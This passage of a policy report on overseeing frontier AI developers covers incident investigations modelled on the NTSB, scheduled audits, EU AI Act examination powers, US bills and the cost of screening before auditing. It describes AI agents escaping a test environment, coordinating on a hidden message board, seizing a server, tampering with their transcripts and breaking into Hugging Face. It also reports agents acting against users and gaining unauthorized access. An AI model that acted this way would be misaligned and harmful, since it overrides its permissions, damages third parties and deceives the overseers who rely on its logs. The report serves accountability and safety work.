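The NTSB needs the manufacturer's expertise, so it invites companies to take part in investigations as "parties", which provide engineers and help establish the facts. Parties can suggest conclusions, but they don't write the analysis or vote on the probable cause. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party. This arrangement would suit AI developers well, since an outsider may need weeks to understand how a company's internal systems fit together.

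Annex 13 states that the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Both make it easier for companies and staff to be candid, though victims can still sue using other evidence. The NTSB doesn't regulate airlines. It makes recommendations to the regulator and others, and can criticize the regulator's mistakes.

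Annex 13 would also help when an incident crosses borders. Under it, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. By the same rule, Australia would lead the investigation of the Medicare breach, and the United States could take part because OpenAI is based there.

The comparison is limited because airliners carry standard recorders built to survive a crash, while AI developers keep logs in their own formats and sometimes lose them. The Hugging Face transcripts had gaps because test environments had reset, and agents had tampered with some of what remained. An AI equivalent of the NTSB would therefore need record-keeping rules in place before an accident, as well as powers to investigate afterward.

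An investigative body would also need staff who understand frontier models, and these are scarce. Until such a body exists, legislators can ask questions, but a letter is a weak tool. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident and its response. Investigators on site could have asked follow-up questions as they heard the answers.

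### Which events deserve an investigation

A threshold based on deaths or financial damage can miss an event that reveals a serious danger but happens to do little harm. The Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold even though hundreds of agents had attacked another company without permission.

OpenAI is now developing triggers based on behavior, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and bypassing another organization's security. A developer can see such behavior before anyone is harmed, so it can act earlier.

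The table shows one possible scale that combines behavior and harm.

| Response | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | An agent tries a blocked website, fails and reports it | Staff review the pattern every month |
| Investigate internally | An agent gets around a control but stays inside the test environment | Staff pause the run and find the cause before restarting it |
| Bring in outside investigators | Agents enter another organization's systems or falsify their records | The investigators publish the facts within 30 days and the causes within a year |
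| Hand over to a public authority | Someone dies or an essential service fails | Officials lead, with power to demand evidence |

Under this scale, OpenAI would have paused its evaluation after the June 27 alert, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff should also move an event up a level if they can't tell how serious it is. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

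Low thresholds for outside investigations can create too much work. METR's earlier report on risks at four developers documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If each had needed three researchers for six days and $400,000 of computing, the total would have been about 800 days of researchers' work and nearly $18 million. Most of the incidents were probably much simpler than the Hugging Face attack, but the potential workload and cost are still a good reason to reserve outside investigations for the worst incidents.

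### Near misses

Under the EU code, developers don't have to report every near miss separately. But if a serious incident follows, they must report any patterns reasonably connected to it, which can include data on near misses.

Investigating after harm has occurred is useful but late. Aviation authorities also investigate near misses. Under Annex 13, a "serious incident" is one with a high probability of an accident, and countries must investigate those involving larger aircraft even if nobody is hurt. A near collision between two airliners on a runway can therefore lead to a full investigation.

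A good way to judge a near miss is to ask what stopped it. If an agent tried to reach the internet and a firewall blocked it as designed, a log entry may be enough. If the agent failed only because it ran out of time, the next one might succeed. On July 4, the agents overloaded OpenAI's server, which exposed their control of it. If they had been less active, they might have kept that control for longer. When only luck prevented an accident, the near miss should get nearly the same investigation as the accident would have.

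Staff also have to be willing to report near misses. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An AI developer could offer similar protection. If it canceled a team's project whenever someone reported that a model had tried to escape, staff would soon stop reporting these attempts, and they would be missing from its log.

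A developer with thousands of minor reports can investigate every case where only luck prevented harm, and a random sample of the rest. The sample is important because staff may not recognize a new kind of danger. At OpenAI, responders saw the message board in June but didn't realize how much it mattered.

### Harms that only appear in aggregate

Some harms never produce an event that anyone would investigate. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 20 of every million conversations, and an update raises this to 30. A hospital with 10,000 conversations a month would go from about one case every five months to one every three or four, a change nobody would notice. Across 10 million conversations, the developer would see about 300 cases instead of 200, a rise too large to be chance.

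The trigger here should be a change in the rate, and continuous monitoring is the right instrument to detect it. Investigators can then compare users who received the update with those who didn't, and read a random sample of conversations from both groups. They shouldn't start with the most shocking case, because it may have a different cause from the other 299.

Agents can cause a similar problem when they divide up work. One transcript may show only an agent answering another agent's question. The researchers at OpenAI pieced together the large joint projects only after their third visit, once they could match most of the messages to the agents that had written and read them. A monitor that reads each transcript separately could miss a plan spread across hundreds of them.

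Some patterns are visible only when reports from several companies are combined. If ten developers each see three similar cases, none of them may investigate, but an authority that received all 30 would have reason to. California's emergency office will send the legislature an anonymized summary of critical safety incidents every year from January 2027, according to O'Melveny. The state's high threshold for these incidents will exclude most of the small ones that could reveal such a pattern.

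## Audits on a schedule and examinations by government

Many weaknesses in an AI company never cause an event that would prompt an investigation. Suppose ten contractors leave a developer each month, and staff forget to close one account in 20. After a year, six former contractors can still log in, yet the company's models score the same on every test and nobody has complained. Someone has to look for weaknesses like this, and scheduling audits is the simplest way to make sure they do.

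### What weakens without anyone noticing

Governance often weakens through exceptions that each seem reasonable. For example, a policy might require the head of safety to approve every release. She approves one urgent launch the day after it happens, and a year later she hears of some launches only when they are publicly announced. An auditor who reads a year of release records together would see the pattern.

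Safety culture is harder to judge because the obvious measurements can mislead. If managers ignore researchers who raise concerns, the researchers may stop raising them, and the drop in reported concerns then looks like an improvement. Confidential interviews can help an auditor find out whether the company has fewer problems or its staff have become less willing to report them.

Scheduled examinations also help when a developer controls whether anyone sees a trigger. In September 2026, a group of organizations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute complained to US Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. In their letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they call for mandatory independent audits because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency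 is voluntary.

A company can also see a warning and fail to understand it. On July 1, ten days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, an outside reviewer reading OpenAI's logs could have found both the agents' message board and the June security alert. The reviewer might also have missed the connection between them, but would not have been the person who had already decided to let the test continue.

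The table gives one possible schedule, with shorter intervals for things that change quickly and are cheap to check.

| What may have weakened | What the examiner does | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | Plants known examples of bad behavior and counts how many staff act on | One month |
| Access to weights and internal systems | Compares open accounts with the current staff list | Three months |
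| Release decisions | Follows a sample of launches from the test results to the final signature | Six months |
| Safety culture | Interviews staff confidentially and checks what happened to last year's concerns | One year |

If staff know the examiner will compare accounts on March 1, they can close the old ones in February. A rule can avoid this by fixing how often the check happens and letting the examiner choose the day. Surprise matters less for the yearly interviews, since a company can't repair its culture in two weeks.

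### The case against fixed dates

Regular reports take time away from safety work, as Microsoft argued in early 2025 while experts were drafting the EU's code of practice. The second draft would have required developers to report every six months on whether their safety frameworks were adequate and being followed. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft objected that these reports were "not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers into producing redundant documents. It wanted developers to report when they updated their frameworks or when a model's risks changed significantly.

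Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on February 10, 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve industry associations shared the concern and still found the reporting duties too cumbersome in the third draft.

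Reports take a larger share of staff time at developers with fewer safety staff. If five people spend four weeks on each report, two reports a year take 40 person-weeks. If each employee works 46 weeks a year, a developer with 200 safety staff would spend about 0.4% of their time on the reports, while one with ten would spend almost 9%.

Anthropic's switch from testing every three months to every six, which it made to protect the quality of the tests, supports part of the objection. But under Microsoft's alternative, a developer reports only when it decides that the risks have shifted, so a regulator that receives no report can't tell whether the risks are unchanged or the developer hasn't checked.

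The final code, published in July 2025, meets the objection about halfway. Developers must assess their frameworks at least once a year after putting a model on the market, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is inadequate or that they have broken it. The six-month interval survives for a different document, the Model Report on each model's risks. It applies only to a developer's most capable models on the market, and the developer can skip the update in any of three cases:

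- The model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk that the developer has identified.

A developer that reported in January and has changed nothing therefore does not have to submit an update in July. If it plans to launch a better model on July 20, its staff can work on that model's report instead. These exemptions remove most of the redundant work that Microsoft complained about.

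However, the exemptions depend only on the model, so a developer that has lost half its security team since January could still skip the July update if its model hasn't changed. The yearly framework assessment should reveal the problem, and developers must also update a Model Report whenever something materially undermines it, but in both cases the developer is judging itself. The AI Office could ask any developer that skips an update to explain in one page which exemption it is using and why.

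### Ask for the records of one case

A regulator can check the quality of a company's paperwork without requiring more of it. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a short exercise in which a company has to reconstruct one recent decision that an AI system influenced and hand over a small file within a set time. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, adjusted for the risk.

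The file should contain four kinds of record:

- The input, the system's output, any human edits and the action taken, all with times.
- The version of the system that was running, with its instructions, important settings and approvals for any material changes.
- The information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from.
- The person responsible, the checks that took place, and the reasons for any later changes.

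In Bouzoukas's example, a company uses AI to sort customer complaints, and a reviewer asks why the system gave a safety complaint low priority. The company has an ethics statement and a governance chart, but it can't produce the record that connects the complaint to the system's output and the final decision, so the reviewer has to rely on what staff say happened.

The same exercise would work at a frontier developer. An examiner could pick one security alert from last month and ask what the agent did, who looked at the alert and why they let the run continue. If three employees each spend two days on the file, at an assumed $1,000 a day, the exercise costs $6,000, a fiftieth of the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit.

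If a company can't reconstruct 20% of its cases, a single drill on a randomly chosen case has only a 20% chance of finding one of them, while monthly drills have about a 93% chance of finding at least one in a year. The examiner has to choose the case, since the company would naturally offer a well-documented one. Some drills should also start from evidence the company doesn't hold, such as a customer's complaint or another organization's record of an attack, because an examiner who chooses from the company's log can't pick an event that is missing from it.

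Bouzoukas says a company that fails a drill should fix its records and take the test again, and doesn't treat the failure as proof of wrongdoing. A pass is also limited evidence of good conduct, since a company can keep perfect records of a reckless decision.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, from mid-February to mid-March 2026, whereas a drill covers one decision at one company. METR designed the process to be repeated regularly and did not tie it to releases, so METR could examine models that customers had never seen.

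The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff monitored the models and how quickly the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one on which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote one report on all four.

METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment. It examined which harmful actions the agents were able to take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether the companies' safeguards would let an attempt succeed (opportunity). It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

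OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before METR's next assessment, which was tentatively planned for late 2026. Even if METR had repeated the work after exactly six months, it would have started in mid-August. A periodic assessment can describe how well companies are prepared, but it can't replace continuous monitoring of agents that might break out of a test at any time.

The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. They could also redact confidential information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

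METR acknowledges that needing good relations with the companies affected what it published. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell from them which of the four companies monitors its agents worst.

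The largest gap is that any company could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it, until the company approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when the findings looked bad. The companies that stayed could also have used the threat of leaving to influence the report, although METR doesn't say that any did. The next round would be more convincing if METR announced the participants at the start and named any that dropped out.

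### The White House accord

Six companies have now promised the US government that they will accept outside examination. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI joined President Trump in signing the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

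- Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The structure resembles the one large companies use for their finances, and it lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers being examined. But the accord created no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

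The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the White House announced that each company had agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for its technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan points out that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

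Desai notes that the accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The announced commitments include no minimum access for auditors, no duty to publish their findings and no penalty for a company that ignores them.

A company that wants a meaningful audit can fill these gaps in its contract with the auditor.

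| Missing term | What could go wrong | What the contract could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Auditors approve whatever controls they find | A written standard that the company can't change during the audit |
| Access | Auditors see policies but not what staff do | Named models, logs and records, and the right to interview any employee |
| Finish date | The audit never ends, so nobody sees a result | A first report by June 30, 2027 |
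| Publication | Only the board learns of a serious fault | A public summary within 30 days, with a note of any redactions |
| Penalty | Managers read the report and carry on | No new release until the auditors confirm that the company has fixed serious faults |

### Why it matters that the auditor comes first

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check. In most fields, auditors need to know what they will check before they can sensibly agree on a price or a list of the records they need. An auditor who signs a contract in December may discover in February that the standard requires access to training records that the contract doesn't cover. The company could then truthfully say that an outside auditor had examined it, even if the auditor never saw those records.

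An auditor who starts early may also help write the standard or design the controls, and would later have to criticize their own work. Desai similarly warns about firms that evaluate controls they helped design. The company could also write a standard it already meets. Because these standards are internal, nothing in the announcement prevents six companies from each adopting a different one.

Hiring an auditor early has one advantage, since the auditor can tell the company when a draft standard is impossible to check. The White House wants controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Two auditors could easily disagree about what is unexpected, but they would be much more likely to agree on whether staff had reviewed every unauthorized connection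 within 24 hours.

A sensible compromise is to sign two contracts. Under the first, in December and January, the auditors would get to know the company and mark any part of the draft standard that they couldn't test, but leave the drafting to others. The second would begin in February, with the finished standard attached and the access and fee based on it.

### What the EU can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its powers under the AI Act to examine providers of general-purpose models without being invited. Articles 90 to 92 describe three steps, each more thorough than the last.

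1. **An alert (Article 90).** A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons.
2. **A request for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, such as test results, along with anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may talk to the developer first.
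3. **An evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under the Act, the higher figure is the limit, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover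 could be fined up to €600 million for refusing access.

Suppose a panel member finds that a new model can plan attacks on power grids, although its developer reported no such ability. The panel sends an alert, and the AI Office asks for the original hacking tests. The office learns from the records that the developer gave the model only 1 million tokens per task, so it appoints experts to repeat the tests with 50 million. The developer doesn't choose the examiner or decide whether the examination goes ahead, which is a large advantage over the voluntary arrangements.

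The Commission can begin an examination without an alert. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first requests on August 24, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The Spanish blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

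Incidents prompted some of the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and asked Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but officials found the documents insufficient.

Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, probably in part because its duties mainly concern models on the EU market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model, but some were copies of a public model, which gives the Commission a stronger argument that the Act covers that attack. If the Act doesn't cover models in internal use, the Commission has the least power over the models that are hardest for outsiders to observe.

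So far, the reported uses of these powers have all been requests for information, so nobody yet knows how well an Article 92 evaluation would work. A developer might argue about how much access it owes, because the article mentions source code but not model weights. The AI Office also needs people who can carry out the tests. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Employees can use these channels to report a trigger that their managers would prefer to ignore.

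The Commission could also use Article 91 on a schedule. If it sent every developer of a systemic-risk model the same 20 questions each March, officials could compare the answers with those from the year before and from other companies. The comparison could show them, before an incident, that a developer had stopped testing for something.

### Three bills in the US Congress

The US government has no equivalent powers, but an order signed in June seeks a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary.

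*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals by members of Congress to make examination compulsory, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force.

| Bill | Who examines the model | What happens before release |
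|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | The developer needs the government's approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards apply, but the government can block a dangerous model |

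The MONITOR Act's approach is the easiest to enforce, since a regulator can see whether a company has put an unapproved model on sale. But it triggers oversight late, at release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so its developer would not yet have needed a license to sell it.

The SAFE AI Act deals with this more directly, because evaluators would test models before a company's own staff used them as well as before customers did. The evaluators would also be on the premises between tests, where they might hear about a strange message board. The government could limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research.

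The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with support from both parties. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called placing truly independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions for overseeing them. A verification organization outside government could do this work, but its independence would depend on who chose and paid it.

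Staffing would be a problem under either approach. If six developers each released a model every two months and each approval took one team 20 business days, the 36 reviews a year would take 720 team-days, enough to keep about three teams busy. Placing five evaluators in each company would take 30 people all year, and they would need enough skill to notice when an engineer's explanation was poor. The government would be competing for these people with the companies they examined.

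Embedded evaluators employed by government would not have to worry about their next contract, but friendships with company staff or the possibility of a better-paid job at the company could still influence their judgment. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, and would let them compare how different developers handle the same risk. The companies would reasonably want strict rules to stop evaluators from taking trade secrets to competitors.

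Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the time horizon for hacking kept doubling every 2.9 months, as in AISI's recent tests, it would grow more than 70-fold before the evaluators started work. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to order an emergency halt, but would have to rely on the companies, voluntary testers and whistleblowers to know when to use it.

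## Choosing an instrument: a worked example with costs and error rates

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has signed the EU code. In March, a model still in training turns out to be much better at hacking than its predecessor. In June, Larkfield wants to let a released model control customers' computers. In September, an AI agent gets out of its test environment and into another company's server.

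### Three events at one developer

The March model solves 26% of the tasks in a 100-task hacking test, up from 12% for the last model. Larkfield uses the 40% threshold and 20-point margin from the earlier example. Because 26% is within that margin, Larkfield has to find out whether a capable attacker could get the model to 40%.

Its own testers can do this fastest. They take a version that rarely refuses and give it up to 50 million tokens for each of the 74 tasks it failed. The tokens cost up to $37,000 at the $10 per million assumed earlier, and two engineers for two weeks cost another $20,000.

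In June, Larkfield needs to know which of its earlier conclusions still hold once the model has its new tools. It can check some of them cheaply by rerunning its automated evaluations, but it also needs outside red-teamers, who should finish before the launch. Four experts working for 20 business days at an assumed $2,000 a day would cost $160,000, plus computing. If they get the model to carry out a harmful task and no alarm goes off, Larkfield should delay the launch and order an audit of its monitoring.

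In September, staff stop the agent, save the records and warn the other company. Outside investigators then take over. Three investigators working for 20 business days at the same rate would cost $120,000. If they used as much computing as METR did at OpenAI, the total would be about $520,000. If records are missing, or there are signs that managers ignored earlier warnings, the problem goes beyond one agent, which would be a reason to order an AAL-2 audit as well.

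In the table, R marks something the EU code requires or expressly allows, P marks a published proposal, and J marks a judgment that neither settles.

| | Hacking score jumps | Model gets new tools | Agent leaves its test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could a capable attacker get the model past the threshold? (R) | Which earlier conclusions still hold? (R) | What happened, and why? (R) |
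| First instrument | Automated evaluation (R) with a large token budget (J) | Automated reruns and outside red-teaming (J) | Incident investigation (R) |
| Deadline | Two weeks (J) | Before customers get the tools (R) | Victim warned within 24 hours (J); serious breach reported within 5 days (R) |
| Examiner | Developer's own testers (R) | Independent outside evaluators (R) | Outside investigators (P) |
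| Access | A version that rarely refuses (P) | The finished product, and a copy with its filters off (R) | Full logs, the model and staff (P) |
| Likely price | $57,000 (J) | $160,000 plus computing (J) | $520,000 (J) |
| Escalate if | The score nears 40% or is still rising (J) | Testers cause harm without setting off an alarm (J) | Records are missing, or managers ignored warnings (J) |
| Next instrument | Outside evaluation (R) | Audit of monitoring (J) | AAL-2 audit (J) |

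Every entry in the "escalate if" row is a judgment. The code requires a safety margin, which according to Samwald and colleagues must also allow for people getting around the model's safeguards. But each developer chooses the size of its margin. A regulator should therefore ask whether Larkfield wrote down its escalation rules before it saw the results.

An instrument is easier to choose when the trigger is a scheduled date, because there is no event to reconstruct. The usual choice is an audit, at AAL-2 or above if the aim is to check whether staff follow procedures.

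### Screening 100 events

Larkfield can look into three events in some depth, but a regulator that oversees many developers might hear of 100 in a year. It could order an audit after every one, or run a cheap automated screen first and audit only the events that the screen flags. The comparison below rests on four assumptions:

- Five of the 100 events are dangerous, meaning that they involve a fault that will cause serious harm unless somebody finds it.
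- The screen flags 80% of the dangerous events and 10% of the safe ones.
- An audit costs $1 million and is always right.
- The screen costs nothing.

On average, the screen flags four of the five dangerous events and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. The regulator therefore pays $13.5 million for 13.5 audits and misses one dangerous event. Auditing all 100 events would cost $86.5 million more and catch the missed event.

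A screen may do much worse than this if models recognize that they are being tested and behave better. If it flags only 40% of the dangerous events, the regulator pays for 11.5 audits and misses three dangerous events. Auditing everything would cost $88.5 million more and catch those three, at $29.5 million each.

| | Screen catches 80% | Screen catches 40% | No screen, audit everything |
|---|---|---|---|
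| Audits | 13.5 | 11.5 | 100 |
| Cost | $13.5 million | $11.5 million | $100 million |
| Dangers found | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Dangers missed | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The weaker screen looks better to anyone who sees only the bills and the audit reports. It costs $2 million less, and the auditors find fewer dangers, so the regulator might conclude that AI systems have become safer.

Doctors have the same problem when they order an expensive test only for patients who test positive on a cheap one. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that a patient whom the first test wrongly clears never gets the second, so the sequence can perform badly even if the second test is excellent. The regulator likewise can't make up for a poor screen by hiring better auditors.

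Dropping the assumption that the screen is free makes little difference. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents that check each other's work, gives a simple condition for when screening saves money. If π is the share of events that are dangerous, *r* the share of those that the screen flags and *f* the share of safe events that it wrongly flags, then the share that goes to audit is

π*r* + (1 − π)*f* = 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135.

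Screening saves money if it costs less than the remaining 86.5% of the price of an audit, or $865,000 per event. An automated evaluation, at $30,000, is well below that limit. But a screen that never flagged anything would save the most money, so the regulator also has to consider what a missed danger would cost.

### What would change the answer

With a screen that catches 80% of dangers, auditing every event is worthwhile if a missed danger would cause more than $86.5 million of harm. With a screen that catches 40%, the threshold is $29.5 million. If a missed danger would cause $50 million of harm, the regulator should therefore audit only flagged events with the first screen, but every event with the second.

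The regulator could also make the screen more sensitive. Suppose a lower threshold lets it catch 95% of dangers but wrongly flag 30% of safe events. The regulator would then pay for 33.25 audits on average, spending $19.75 million more than before to find 0.75 more dangers. That is about $26 million for each extra danger, much less than the $86.5 million for each extra danger it would pay by auditing everything.

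Real checkers involve a similar trade-off. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), AI models checked a smaller model's answers to hard math problems. A cheap checker accepted 42% of the wrong answers. A stronger one accepted only about 5%, but it also rejected some correct answers, since it rejected 46% of all answers and only 39% were wrong.

Auditors make mistakes too. When two tests are used in sequence, their combined detection rate is the product of their individual rates, according to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on testing for tropical diseases. If the screen catches 80% of dangers and auditors recognize 90% of those they examine, together they find 72%, or 3.6 of the five. Auditing everything would find 4.5. The same $86.5 million would now find 0.9 more dangers, at about $96 million each. If auditors also wrongly judged 5% of safe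 systems dangerous, auditing everything would block almost five safe systems, while screening first would block about 0.5.

Delay can cost far more than the audit itself. If each audit delays a product by two months, and each month costs the developer $5 million in lost sales, the total cost of an audit rises from $1 million to $11 million.

The table shows how much the regulator or the developers would pay for each additional danger found by auditing everything. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

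| Assumption | Screen catches 80% | Screen catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $86.5 million | $29.5 million |
| Audits find 90% of dangers | $96 million | $33 million |
| Only one event in 100 is dangerous | $447 million | $150 million |
| Each audit also causes $10 million in delay | $952 million | $325 million |

A limited release during the audit reduces this cost. But if a dangerous system is already in wide use, the delay harms the public instead. A fault that causes $2 million of harm a week would cause $24 million during a 12-week audit unless the developer restricted the system first.

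### Why two instruments can miss the same fault

Multiplying the detection rates works only if the two instruments' errors are unrelated. If they tend to miss the same dangers, the second has a lower detection rate among those the first missed, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains. Suppose the audit detects 90% of dangers overall but only 60% of those the screen missed. Auditing every event would then find only 0.6 more dangers than auditing just the flagged ones, at a cost of about $144 million per additional danger found.

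Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both do so is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With error rates of 10% and 5%, both checkers would be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors were unrelated, and up to 5% of the time if the weaker checker also made every error the better one made. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of pairs of AI models. If the checkers' errors had that correlation, both would be wrong about 2.1% of the time, about four times the rate for unrelated errors.

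Two examinations of Larkfield could share errors in several ways. The safety team and the auditors might both read logs from which a software fault had deleted the worst runs. They might use the same AI model to grade what agents did, or both allow only 2 million tokens for a task that takes 30 million. In each case the auditors would confirm the safety team's conclusion, and readers would take this as independent evidence even though both examinations had the same flaw.

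Using a different AI model as the second checker helps less than it might seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Those models are now old, but if the trend has continued, AI checkers have become worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

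Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps. Among 15 models with public weights, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internals. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. An examiner choosing a second checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

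Teams that work from the same instructions can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). At least two of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with the 115 expected from unrelated faults. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the written specification. A vague safety standard could mislead two audit teams in the same way.

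A second check is still worth having. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Larkfield can make its second check more useful by giving the auditors the raw logs and letting them choose their own grading model and token budget. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues want several teams with "no shared dependencies".

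An examiner can also find some shared errors cheaply, without knowing the right answers, by asking two AI checkers whether an agent stayed within its permissions and, separately, whether it exceeded them. If both checkers say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. This won't catch checkers that give consistent but wrong answers, for example if both say yes to the first question and no to the second when the agent did exceed its permissions.

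### Auditing events that the screen passed

The regulator in this example was told that its screen catches 80% of dangers. A real regulator would have to estimate that rate, and it can't do so by auditing only flagged events. Every danger its auditors found would be one the screen had caught, so a screen that catches 40% would appear to catch everything.

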